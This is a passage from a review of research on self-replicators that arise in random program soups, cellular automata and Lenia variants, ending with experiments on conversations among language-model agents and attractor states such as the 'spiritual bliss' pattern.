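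The soup's figure of 5 million falls in the middle of this table. Knierim and colleagues emphasise the last column, where even the slowest walk beats the soup. They conclude that random mutation with a well-chosen distribution finds replicators at least as well as interaction does.

In the first two columns, however, interaction does better than mutation. At the soup's own pace, mutation that treats all bytes alike is 40 to 90 times slower than interaction. Even with the soup's own byte frequencies, the walk needs two to four times as many programs as the soup does. So interaction must contribute something besides the mix of bytes, perhaps by copying short stretches of code that already work. It is a much better search than mutation that uses no information about the language, but worse than mutation that uses a little.

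### Blocking combinations

If interaction assembles replicators from parts, preventing the parts from combining should prevent replicators. Agüera y Arcas had presented evidence that it does. PodRocket's *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation*, which summarizes his argument, describes symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into one, as the main source of novelty in evolution. It reports that blocking deep trees of such mergers prevented the soup's transition entirely.

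Knierim and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, repeated the blocking experiment with the new detector. They define a merger as the copying of a run of two or more bytes that no earlier step had copied together. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, so they form a family tree. A merger's depth is its level in the tree, and its width is the number of different ancestors that contributed to it. Whenever an interaction produced a merger beyond a set limit, the software cancelled the interaction and restored both programs.

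Replicators still appeared, and limits as low as two only slowed them somewhat. The strictest setting banned all copying, so programs could change a byte only by raising or lowering it by one. Replicators took much longer to form there, but they did form in 40% of runs lasting 50 million epochs.

The limits did stop replicators from taking over, partly because of how a merger is defined. A new replicator's first full copy of itself usually combines bytes that had never been copied together, so it can exceed the limit. If it does, the software cancels the copy and the replicator never multiplies, so a count of takeovers would miss it.

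### What changes in the 2024 conclusions

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly from interaction, rather than from mutation or a lucky start. The 2026 results undermine the contrast with mutation, since random changes alone also produce replicators, and quickly if the bytes are well chosen. They also overturn the claim that replicators can't form without deep trees of mergers.

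The 2024 runs without mutation still show that interaction can produce replicators by itself, and the later paper accepts this. Takeover also requires interaction, because programs that never meet can't overwrite one another. Replicators present by chance at the start are too rare to account for takeovers in 40% of runs. At one replicator in 29 million programs, only about one in 220 soups of 131,072 programs would start with one.

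That last calculation applies a replicator density from one dialect of BFF to a soup in another, and the density may differ a great deal between them. The main 2026 dialect, bff_selfmove, has a single copy instruction, which also moves the read head. A full run in 2024 involved about a billion interactions. If a replicator had formed every 2.5 million interactions, as in bff_selfmove, each run would have produced about 400. Since 22% of planted replicators took over, nearly every run should have ended in a takeover, yet 60% did not. Replicators in the 2024 dialect must therefore be much rarer than in bff_selfmove, or much more fragile than the planted one. Knierim and colleagues report very similar results in several other variants, so the comparison between interaction and chance may hold more widely than the individual figures do.

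A substrate where replicators need much more information would be a harder test of both explanations. SUBLEQ is probably such a substrate, and the 2024 soups in that language produced no replicators.

Knierim and colleagues still think that biology gains a great deal from recombination, the exchange of genetic material between organisms, but they no longer consider interaction in BFF a good model of it. They regard finding a better model as an open problem. Their detector identifies only programs that can copy themselves into random bytes. It would probably miss a program that needs a particular neighbour's help, as the members of Amoeba's colonies did, so interaction may still find cooperating groups sooner than chance does.

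## How replicators change once they exist

The first replicator to take over a soup may soon be replaced. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw several early kinds of replicator coexist in most of their runs with 16-byte Z80 programs, until programs that used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory displaced them. The Intel 8080, an older relative of the Z80, lacks those instructions. Its replicators always seemed to be two bytes repeated over and over, and no better design ever replaced them.

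*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes the same kind of succession in a Z80 soup where programs also benefit from doing arithmetic.

### A soup with sums to do

The population consisted of 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided equally among 32 square grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial to compute. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear (2n, for example), ten were quadratic and four were cubic. Before a program could interact, the software tested it alone on three whole numbers from 0 to 15, putting each input in register D, one of the processor's small internal stores, and reading the answer from register E. A program that got all three answers right had a probability close to 1 of going on to interact, and any other program had a probability of 0.3.

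Interactions worked as in the 2024 soup, except that a program's partner was usually a neighbour. A program that answered correctly got about three times as many chances to run beside a partner, but these helped it spread only if its own code did the copying.

### From chains to block copying

The early replicators were chains of "load" and "push" instructions. One is the byte pair 01 C5, in hexadecimal, repeated sixteen times. The processor reads 01 as an instruction to load the next two bytes, C5 and 01, into a pair of registers, and the C5 after them as an instruction to push those two bytes onto the stack. The stack starts at the far end of the joined tape, inside the partner, and grows backward, so each push writes another piece of the pattern there. Every four bytes of the chain write only two bytes of copy, so one pass through the program fills half of the partner. To write the rest,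 the processor has to run on into the bytes it has just written. The chain takes up the whole program, leaving no room for anything else.

The replicators that displaced the chains use LDIR, an instruction that copies a block of memory. It needs a source address, a destination and a count. The software set the source and the count to zero before each run, so a program had only to set the destination to 32, where its partner began. That takes four bytes in all, and the other 28 can hold anything. (LDIR treats a count of zero as 65,536, so it goes on copying harmlessly around the tape until the run ends.)

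A program that also computes something has to stop copying first, so it must set the count as well. One evolved program copies itself and computes n + 1 in nine bytes:

| Bytes | What they do |
|---|---|
| E0 | nothing as an instruction, but the value also serves as the partner's address |
| 5E | load that value as the destination |
| 0E 09 | set the count to 9 |
| ED B0 | copy nine bytes into the partner (LDIR) |
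| 14 | add 1 to the input in register D |
| 5A | move the result to register E |
| 76 | halt |

The number of solved tasks fell as the chains spread and rose once block copying displaced them. The single byte 5A, which copies register D into register E, is enough to compute f(n) = n, so programs could probably solve the easiest tasks before any of them could replicate. A chain overwrote such code in every partner it reached and had no room for arithmetic code of its own. Once programs switched to block copying with LDIR, copying and arithmetic could spread together.

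Block copying also withstands mutation better. The researchers changed one random byte of a replicator, let it copy itself, and repeated this for one, four or eight rounds, with 100 trials of each. They describe the compact designs as more robust. A random change hits one of the four working bytes of the shortest LDIR program only one time in eight, whereas every byte in a chain is part of the copying code. About a third of these LDIR programs should therefore survive eight changes, even if every hit to a working byte is fatal. Since the error threshold applies only to working bytes, the LDIR program can also tolerate a higher mutation rate.

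Selecting for faster copying can make replicators less likely to evolve new functions, as LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) found in Avida in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*. They took 75 replicators from a billion random programs of 15 instructions, this time with the length fixed, and sorted nearly all of them into two classes by how they copied. The larger class had 62 replicators, including all those that evolved the fastest copying. For 26 of the 62, at least one of ten populations evolved a new logical function. That number fell to seven when LaBar and colleagues first selected for copying speed alone for 1,000 generations. In the smaller class, ten of the 12 replicators evolved new functions either way.

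In the larger class, programs with a copying loop speed up by adding copy instructions to the loop. A program whose loop has five instructions, one of them a copy, needs 85 steps to reproduce, according to the study's formula. Adding a second copy instruction makes the loop longer but cuts the total to 54 steps. The added instruction also takes up one of only 15 places, and any later change to it would slow the program down. Faster copying uses up space in Avida, whereas the better copier in the Z80 soup freed space. So whether a takeover by better copiers helps or prevents new functions depends on the instruction set.

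### Removing the tasks and the block-copy instructions

The researchers ran 100 soups with the tasks and 100 without to find out whether the tasks had driven the change. The tasks made compact replicators take over sooner. Programs in the soups without tasks always interacted, so the slower change there wasn't due to a lack of interactions.

They then disabled LDIR and two related instructions, leaving only LDD, which copies a single byte and moves both addresses back by one. A program now needed its own loop around LDD, and the version in the mutation tests takes eleven bytes. Such loops evolved and displaced the chains when there were tasks to solve. Without tasks, the loops had still not fully displaced the chains after ten million epochs, ten times the usual length of a run.

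This helps to explain the stagnation on the 8080. Chains copy well enough that loops have little advantage as copiers. Once programs are rewarded for arithmetic, the loop's spare bytes become useful. But the 8080 soup was one long tape without separate programs, so it is only partly comparable to the Z80 soup without tasks.

### Charging for running time

Each test could last up to 512 steps, and the researchers made long runs costly. If a program answered correctly after k steps on average, its chance of interacting was

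1 − C × k/512

where C set the size of the penalty, normally 0.3. They tried eight values of C from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs of each. Higher penalties made programs run for fewer steps without changing how often tasks were solved. The programs saved steps mostly by acquiring an instruction to halt once the answer was ready.

A few programs came to use register D to behave differently in tests and interactions. D always held zero during an interaction, but during a test it held the input, which was zero only one time in 16. Some of these programs halted only when D wasn't zero. Others skipped the copying during tests, when it was useless because the software discarded the copy. One program that computes n² does this with two bytes, ED B0, that the processor can read in two ways. If D is zero, a jump lands where the processor reads them as the copy instruction LDIR. Otherwise, the processor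 reads them as part of an address inside a longer instruction and copies nothing.

Conditional halting became more common as the penalty rose, but it was always a minority strategy. At the normal penalty, a correct program has a 70% chance of interacting if it never halts and a 97% chance if it halts after 55 steps. Skipping the copy saves at most another 46 steps and adds less than three percentage points, which may explain why these refinements stayed rare. The penalty applied only to tests, but it also changed how programs reproduced, because the same code ran during tests and reproduction.

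### Why isolated populations get stuck

The hard tasks depended on exchange between niches. In the standard runs, 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population rather than from the immediate neighbourhood. With no exchange, the population solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. When half of the partners came from anywhere, performance on higher-order tasks also dropped.

Making the isolated populations larger did not make up for their isolation. The researchers gave each task its own population as large as the whole linked system, or 32 times the size of a niche. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

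For each lineage, the researchers recorded which solved niche had last supplied it with material, and they found that certain tasks were regular stepping stones to others. They then gave all the niches the same series of tasks in order. A series based on these family trees, starting with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n, did much better on quadratics and cubics than one that went from n to n² to n³. A formula that looks simple in algebra may not be simple for the Z80 processor, which can't multiply, so programs add repeatedly instead. One evolved program computes n² + n by adding n to a total n + 1 times, while another computes n² by doing the same and then subtracting n.

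It's less clear what passed between niches. The records show where replicating material came from, but not where task-solving code came from. Pieces of programs from different niches may have combined, or whole programs may have moved and then mutated. Most of the leading replicators the researchers inspected copied themselves without mixing in code from a second parent. This fits Knierim and colleagues' view that such interactions are a poor model of recombination.

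### What the designers still supply

A control experiment measured the cost of having programs copy themselves. In 2,000 runs the researchers let the software do the copying, so that programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and compared them with 2,000 ordinary runs:

| Tasks | Solved when programs copy themselves | Solved when the software copies them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | in most runs | in most runs |
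| 10 quadratic | in about 50–60% of runs | in over 96% of runs on average |
| 4 cubic | in 3.8–7.0% of runs | in 21.0–30.8% of runs |

Self-copying thus made the hard tasks harder. It led to more varied routes to solutions, but this variety didn't make solutions more frequent. The same task had a wider range of parent niches across runs, and a higher mutation rate in the control did not reproduce this variety.

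Nobody wrote the replicators or the solutions by hand, but the designers set nearly all the other conditions that made them useful. They chose a processor with a block-copy instruction and set its registers so that four bytes were enough to use it. They also wrote the tasks, divided the population into niches, fixed the rate of exchange and rewarded right answers with more interactions. Growth in complexity depended on spare room in the programs and some advantage in filling it, and the designers supplied that advantage.

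How far the programs went also depended on the list of tasks. In an extended experiment with 64 niches, the researchers added polynomials of the fourth, fifth and sixth degree. One program then evolved that computes n⁶ + n² + n, still within 32 bytes and with its copying code included. There is no room to store each power of n separately, so it works on the nested form

n(1 + n(1 + n⁴))

and keeps a single running total, which it multiplies by n five times, adding 1 on two of the passes. This is Horner's method, a standard technique for evaluating polynomials. It is an impressive result for a soup that began as random bytes, but the researchers had to add the harder problem first. Nothing in the experiment shows that the programs would become more complex once they ran out of tasks.

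### Can a population set its own problems?

Selection pressure could come from other programs instead of a designer's tasks. In Ray's Tierra, parasites evolved that copied themselves by exploiting other programs. Some programs then evolved immunity, and later parasites evolved ways around it. Nobody had specified these problems in advance. But Tierra started from a self-copying program that Ray wrote, and the first replicators in a random soup may be much less adaptable.

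Diversity can also last without tasks. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran their Forth soup on a grid, one replicator filled the space, and its descendants then split into different kinds that were still competing after 20,000 steps. All of them were variations on copying, and none had acquired a second function like the arithmetic in the Z80 soup.

Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician who ran some of the first experiments in artificial life, encountered both parasites and stagnation in 1953. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe and rebuild his system in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. The system is a row of cells, each empty or holding a whole number. In each generation, a number n copies itself n cells away, to the right if n is positive and to the left if it is negative. If another number m already occupies that cell, n also copies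 itself m cells from its original position. A separate rule, which Barricelli called a norm, resolves collisions.

The copying of single numbers is therefore built in. But random starts also produced groups of numbers that reproduced together, along with parasites that could reproduce only beside a host. In Barricelli's larger runs, of up to 512 cells and 5,000 generations, one simple group took over and the whole row fell into a repeating cycle, which he called "organized homogeneity".

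Barricelli reported two ways to keep a population from getting stuck. One was to apply different norms in different parts of the row, and the other was to run several worlds in parallel and occasionally exchange segments between them. The second closely resembles the linked niches of the Z80 soup. He also gave his groups a task, decades before the Z80 study. When two groups competed for the same place, the numbers in them encoded moves in a game called TacTix, and the winner reproduced. Their play improved over the generations. As Ashford and colleagues point out, Barricelli had too little computing power to test his claims about these organisms rigorously, so the Z80 experiments are much stronger evidence that limited exchange can prevent stagnation.

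## Surveys of cellular automata: how common are rules that allow self-copying?

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells with a rule for updating them. It has no programs and no copy instruction. Von Neumann designed his replicator in this kind of grid. In John Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. This rule is written B3/S23, where B stands for birth and S for survival.

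In a cellular automaton, the rule is the whole substrate. A simple family of rules is finite, so a researcher can test every member and find what fraction allow self-copying. A successful simulation or an impossibility proof, like the one Cotler and colleagues gave for their universal automaton, covers only one substrate and can't give that fraction. The program soups can't either, since they covered only a handful of hand-picked languages.

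### Two rules that came out of a search

*Emergence of self-replicating structures in a cellular automata space* (Chou and Reggia, 1997) presented a rule under which self-replicating loops form on a random grid. *Self-Replicating Structures* (Reggia, Lohn and Chou, 1998) reports that loops formed in 80 of 81 simulations, on grids from 50 by 50 to 200 by 200 cells. The one failure occurred on a small, sparsely filled grid, where all activity had stopped by step 95.

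The loops work much like Langton's designed ones. The smallest is a square of four cells, made up of two pieces of path, one instruction to grow and one to turn left. Until such a square forms, loose components follow a version of the Game of Life, which keeps rearranging them. Each cell of the square has the other three as neighbours, so a clause in the rule can detect the arrangement and mark all four cells as parts of one structure. Different clauses then apply to them, and the square starts to replicate. In one run the first square formed at step 8, and there were four loops by step 51.

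A working loop can easily form by chance. A loose component can be in six states, because the growth instruction can point in four directions. If all six are equally common, about one in 324 fully occupied squares is a working loop. Chou deliberately designed this route from a random grid to a first loop, which *Self-Replicating Structures in a Cellular Automata Space* (1996) calls a "bootstrap procedure". The grid is strictly unseeded, but the rule, whose listing fills about a dozen pages, contains the plan for the replicator. The Brainfuck variant with a self-copying byte raised the same difficulty.

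*Emergence of Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (Yang, 2024) reports a two-state rule called "Outlier", found by genetic programming, which breeds and mutates candidate rules. On a sparse random grid, small clusters form and keep changing shape, and some periodically duplicate. If the grid is sparse enough, the clusters gather into larger formations that also replicate.

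Hintze and Bohm (2025), in *Rethinking Self-Replication*, checked that this was copying. They traced every cluster's ancestry by working out, for each live cell, which cells one step earlier had caused it. They counted a cluster as a self-replicator only if it gave rise to at least two copies that did not depend on each other. A glider, a Life pattern that moves by re-forming itself a little further along, fails this test because its copies form a single line of descent. One Outlier cluster appeared 2,439 times in 10,000 steps. Only 344 of these had offspring, but the lineage reached 15 generations. Each copy usually took 675 or 778 steps, during which the pattern broke into separate pieces that later merged. The run confirms the copying, but it started from a five-cell cluster chosen because it doesn't die out. The evidence that copying can start unaided comes from Yang's random grids.

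According to Hintze and Bohm, the search that found Outlier evaluated hundreds of thousands of rules and favoured varied behaviour. Such a search is selection by the experimenter, even when the starting grid is random, and it can be very powerful. Reggia and colleagues chose a small pattern in advance and used a genetic algorithm to look for a rule that would make it replicate. They succeeded in 93% of runs for patterns of two components, 22% for three and 2% for four. *Computational Discovery of Instructionless Self-Replicating Structures in Cellular Automata* reports success with fairly arbitrary patterns of 50 components or more. If an experimenter can find a rule to copy almost any chosen pattern, finding one such rule is very little evidence of how common they are.

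### Testing every Life-like rule

In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) tested all 2¹⁸ (262,144) rules of the same form as Life. Each rule has 18 yes-or-no entries, which determine whether a cell will be live at the next step based on whether it is live now and how many live neighbours it has, from zero to eight.

The census used three tests, which Yin illustrates with HighLife, or B36/S23. This rule differs from Life only in that a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes to life. It has a well-known small replicator, and the illustration starts with one copy of it:

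1. **Proliferation.** One cluster becomes ten within 112 steps.
2. **A longer run.** By step 160 there are 13 clusters, so the copying has continued.
3. **Causation.** Alone on an empty grid, a single pattern becomes eight clusters. After the deletion of one of its cells, it stays at one. The pattern's own structure is therefore necessary for the copying.

In the census, Yin ran each rule from two random 64-by-64 grids, one with 15% of its cells live and one with 35%. A rule passed the first test if, over 256 steps, the number of separate clusters kept rising or copies of one shape accumulated. For the third test, Yin took a multiplying cluster from an early stage of a run, checked that it could replicate alone, and then deleted a single cell in each of ten trials. The rule passed if at least half of the deletions stopped replication.

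| Test | Rules tested | Rules that passed |
|---|---|---|
| proliferation over 256 steps | 262,144 | 20,152 (7.69%) |
| proliferation over 512 steps | 1,000 of those | 978 (97.8%) |
| isolation and deletion of cells | those 978 | 203 (20.8%) |

Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of 1.56% of all rules, or about 4,100. In these cases, the replicating pattern arose from a random grid, and nobody had selected the rule for its behaviour. The census is therefore better evidence that self-copying can arise without a copy instruction than either Outlier or the loops.

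The first figure, 7.69%, is much weaker evidence of copying. The Game of Life passes the proliferation test, although Hintze and Bohm know of no self-replicating cluster in it. Random grids in Life settle into many identical small blocks, but the blocks don't produce one another.

The estimate of 1.56% could be too high, but most of the known problems would make it too low. Another 571 of the 978 rules had patterns that replicated alone and kept doing so after losing a cell. The estimate excludes these rules, so it misses replicators that can withstand damage. Including them would raise it to about 6%, but would also count trivial copying. For example, the 262,144 rules include an eight-neighbour version of the adding rule that Doubrovinski analysed, under which every pattern multiplies, damaged or not. A further 119 rules had clusters that multiplied on a random grid but not alone, which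 Yin compares to Outlier's scattered replicators.

The screen may also have missed many rules. Yin re-ran 2,500 rules that had failed it, for 512 steps, and 66% passed. Yin treats these as false positives. But the second test in the table uses the same longer run, so its 97.8% pass rate is weak confirmation when two-thirds of the failed rules pass as well. Only rules that passed the first screen went on to the causal test, so the 1.56% excludes any replicators among the others.

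### Density, background and the edge of chaos

Yin mapped the rules on two axes. The first is rule density, λ, the share of a rule's 18 entries that produce a live cell. It is 3/18, or 0.17, for Life and 0.22 for HighLife. Langton had proposed that complex behaviour concentrates at a critical density, the "edge of chaos", between rules under which activity dies out and rules under which it becomes disorderly.

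Density doesn't distinguish between a rule that keeps live cells alive and one that fills empty space. The second axis, background stability or F, measures how readily dead cells come to life. Each number of live neighbours s that causes a birth contributes (1 − s/8)², and F is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for all nine possible values of s. Births that need few neighbours therefore count most. For HighLife, with births at three and six:

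F = (25/64 + 4/64) / (204/64) = 29/204 ≈ 0.14

Despite its name, F rises as the background becomes less stable.

Rules pass the first test most often when λ is about 0.15 to 0.25 and F is about 0.2 to 0.3, where the pass rate peaks at around 14%. The peak moves along the F axis if births are given different weights, but it doesn't disappear. The high pass rate there doesn't mean that most of the passing rules are there. Only 4,048 of the 262,144 rules have a density below 0.25, so at least 16,104 of the 20,152 that passed (about 80%) have a density of 0.25 or more.

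To find the edge of chaos, Yin measured the Derrida coefficient, which shows whether a small disturbance dies out or spreads. Each trial runs a half-full grid and a copy with one cell flipped for ten steps. The coefficient is the average of δₜ₊₁/δₜ over many trials, where δₜ is the number of cells that differ between the two grids at step t. The difference shrinks if the coefficient is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so a value of 1 marks the edge.

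The average coefficient was 0.76 for rules with densities below 0.1, 1.41 for densities from 0.1 to 0.2, and 1.63 for densities from 0.2 to 0.3. Replication therefore peaks above the edge, in a region that Yin calls weakly supercritical. This makes some sense, because a pattern can't spread copies under a rule that damps every change. But "weakly" understates how far above the edge the passing rules were. They averaged 1.81, so a difference nearly doubles at every step, while failing rules averaged 1.39, closer to the edge.

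Something else must keep patterns intact, and Yin proposes approximate conservation of mass, the number of live cells. In samples of 300 passing and 300 failing rules, mass changed at each step by an average of 21% of the grid's area (about 860 of 4,096 cells) under passing rules and 34% under failing ones. Passing rules therefore conserve mass only in comparison with failing ones. Even so, mass conservation was the best single predictor in a statistical model that also included density, background stability and two measures of spatial structure.

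Yin also compared passing rules with failing ones matched for λ and F, to check whether position on the map explained the difference. The reported effect size and p-value are identical to those in the unmatched comparison. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it's hard to know how much the matching controlled for.

### Larger neighbourhoods and longer searches

Among the 1,024 rules in which a cell has only four neighbours, 33.2% passed when Yin ran each rule from four random starts at each density for 512 steps. Only 4.79% passed with the detection effort used in the main census. Since the difference in effort alone changed the pass rate about sevenfold, a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure used to measure it.

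With matched effort, the rate rises from 4.79% for four neighbours to 7.69% for eight and 16.69% for 24. Yin attributes this to cells with more neighbours having more information to work with. But some or all of the second increase could come from the sampling. The figure for 24 neighbours comes from a sample of 10,000 rules spread evenly over densities up to one half. Rules with densities below 0.25, which pass most often, make up roughly two-fifths of that sample but only 1.5% of the eight-neighbour family.

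The same applies to a sample of three-state rules, of which 15.55% passed. In the much larger family that contains Outlier, a cell's next state can depend on how its live neighbours are arranged as well as on their number. Only 3.57% of those rules passed, despite the same favourable sampling. Rules with more freedom were less likely to produce multiplying patterns, perhaps because more of them are chaotic.

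### Conserving mass in Lenia

The census can show only a correlation between conservation and proliferation. Experiments with Lenia, a continuous relative of Life, compare the results of a rule with and without conservation. Each cell in Lenia holds a value between 0 and 1. The rule takes a weighted average over a surrounding region, passes it through a bell-shaped function to get a growth value, and adds a small fraction of that growth to the cell's value. Some settings produce compact moving patterns that look like microscopic animals, but with most settings everything dies out or spreads across the grid.

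Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, modified the cellular automaton Lenia by treating its growth value as an attraction, so that matter flows toward more attractive places and the total amount stays constant. They ran 105 random parameter sets in both systems. Most sets produced compact patterns in Flow-Lenia, while most produced empty or exploding patterns in Lenia.

Papadopoulos and Guichard (2025), in *MaCE*, used a simpler scheme. At each step, a cell divides all its matter among itself and its eight neighbours, and the share that goes to cell k is

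e^(βAₖ) / Σⱼ e^(βAⱼ)

where A is a cell's attraction and β sets how strongly matter favours the most attractive cells. The nine shares add up to 1, so nothing is lost. Moving patterns appeared under 83 of 100 random rules, as judged by eye. The researchers had drawn those rules with a method that already worked well in Lenia, and when they chose each parameter independently the figure fell to about 61%.

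Plantec and colleagues changed only the conservation of matter, so their result is stronger causal evidence than Yin's correlation, but it concerns persistence, not copying. Part of that persistence is guaranteed, because conserved matter cannot vanish. Exact conservation also hinders replication, because new copies need material and none can be created. HighLife's replicator makes new live cells as it multiplies, but Combinatory Chemistry conserves its combinators exactly, and its self-reproducer died out for lack of food.

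Papadopoulos and Guichard got around this by steadily draining matter from the patterns and returning it to the grid as food. Some patterns fed, grew and divided, but they had no way to pass on variations. Plantec and colleagues made this possible by attaching some of the rule's parameters to the matter, so that the parameters move with it. Variants competed for matter on the same grid, and some displaced others. Because the inheritance was built into the rule, this experiment can't show whether it would arise on its own.

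### From automata to other substrates

The census can help someone choosing a new automaton decide where to look. Yin notes that Brown and Sneppen also found replicators mainly at low activity in a three-state extension of Life. Visual interest is not a useful guide, because passing the first test had almost no correlation (−0.002) with a published score for visual variety.

The correlations are less reliable even among other kinds of automata. The difference in conservation was larger for three-state rules than for two-state ones, but with four neighbours it was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The percentages also give every rule equal weight, whereas people don't choose programming languages or agent frameworks at random from all possible ones. The 1.56% rate among Life-like rules is therefore not the probability that another substrate will allow self-copying.

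These measures lose some of their meaning when applied to programs. A soup has no empty background for F to describe. Its closest equivalent to mass is the number of bytes, which is constant in both BFF and SUBLEQ, so conservation in this sense can't explain why replicators arose only in BFF.

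## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can be unseeded only in the weak sense, unlike program soups and cellular automata. For each experiment, it therefore matters what persisted, what kept it going, and whether the prompt or training data already contained it.

### Many copies of one model

Most of these experiments build all their agents from the same model, so agreement among the agents doesn't by itself show that they influenced one another. If the model nearly always picks the letter A, for example, 24 agents could all pick A without ever communicating. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) offered their agents the whole alphabet. Single agents overwhelmingly preferred A before they had any memory of one another, and the groups always settled on it.

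This is the main confound in such experiments. A pattern may recur because every agent has the same weights, not because the agents sustain it. Several controls can help to separate the two explanations:

| Control | If the weights alone produce the pattern | If the group sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| run each agent alone | it appears anyway | it doesn't appear |
| shuffle messages, so that agents receive real messages from other conversations | it survives | it breaks down |
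| mix different models | each model keeps its own habits | habits spread between models |
| replace members | newcomers show it even if they can't see the group's past | newcomers show it only if they can |
| repeat the run from the same start | it is the same every time | it may differ between runs but last within each |

None of these is decisive by itself. An agent running alone needs to read as much text as it would in a group, because a long text can change a model's output no matter who wrote it. Mixing models doesn't remove everything they share. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies a survey with 119 possible positions on human nature, morality and reality. The models agreed on about half of the positions without communicating. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that models with common training data are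 not independent samples.

### Conversations that drift toward bliss

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no task. The prompts were open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space to represent silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average.

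Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. Conversations reached the state from very different starting points, which is one mark of an attractor. In automated safety tests that gave the model a specific, sometimes harmful, task or role, about 13% of conversations got there within 50 turns. But the state was easy to avoid, since copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually with warm thanks and no spiritual content.

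Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that each copy sends back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, and that these small increases compound. As an illustration, if each turn were 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would double in about seven turns and grow about seventeenfold in 30. Such compounding would explain both the long drift and the milder endings of the short conversations.

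If this is right, the persistent pattern is a style of writing. The model's weights determine which style the conversation moves toward, and the transcript sustains it because each copy reads everything written so far. Two agents are probably not needed, since the copies have the same weights and read the same transcript, apart from the labels that mark which turns are their own. The conversation is therefore close to one model writing both parts of a dialogue.

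Single models can produce at least the first stage. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments that prompted individual models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to keep attending to their own processing. The models then wrote first-person reports of experience, which resembled one another across families more closely than the responses to control prompts did. However, the prompt had introduced the subject, which the copies of Claude Opus 4 reached on their own.

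Models from more than one company can reach the full state of spiritual bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had six models from different companies each talk to a copy of itself for 60 messages, and several reached it. They then asked the models survey questions with the finished dialogue still in the input, and the answers shifted.

### Agents left alone

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no partner and no task. He ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run. The agent's final output in one cycle became part of its input in the next. The agent could also store notes and message a human operator, who gave minimal replies.

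The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent, for example, designed an algorithm modelled on ants that leave warning trails, then looked for bugs in its own code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it first reread its notes about itself. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

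The pattern depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all three of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three. Grok 4 followed a different pattern in each run. If the choice of model made no difference, fewer than one of the six models, on average, would show the same pattern in all three runs.

Claude Opus 4.1 is closely related to the model in Anthropic's conversations, so its runs suggest that the tendency to turn to its own nature comes from the weights and doesn't depend on a partner. The prompt may have helped, because it told each agent that it was autonomous and existed in cycles, which gave an agent with no task an obvious subject to write about.

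### One model draws another toward its own habits

Pairing models with different weights can show whether a habit spreads between them. Ko and Geiping staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Each model first debated a copy of itself. Then seven models debated one another in 17 pairings. To compare the results, they converted every message into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar messages had similar lists.

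Debates between copies of the same model ended in a region characteristic of that model. These regions were still distinct when both sides had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds. When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than the final messages from each model's debates with its own copy.

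Ko and Geiping also measured which model had moved. Let s_A and s_B be the points where A and B end when each debates its own copy, and m_A the point where A ends when it debates B. The pull on A is

(m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A pull of 0 means that A moved no closer to B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means that A reached it. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, with an average pull of 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, at 0.27, and its partners moved further toward it than it moved toward them.

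These figures may overstate the influence. Each s_A reflects the quirks of the particular debates it comes from. Further debates would have different quirks, and in a space of this kind that difference would tend to look like a move toward other models even if the partner had no effect. Applying the same formula to repeated debates between copies would show how much of the measured influence is real.

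The changes in style are more direct evidence that agents influence one another. Another model scored each message for traits such as flattery and rebuttal. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and other models did so more when paired with Claude than with copies of themselves. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Shared weights can't explain a change that depends on the partner, so here one agent did alter another's behaviour. Opinions didn't follow the same pattern. Grok 4.1 held an extreme position throughout, while GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it.

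A self-sustaining habit would also have to persist after its source is gone. Ko and Geiping studied only pairs of models, so they could not see whether a model that had picked up Claude's habit would pass it to a third model.

### Conventions that the weights do not settle

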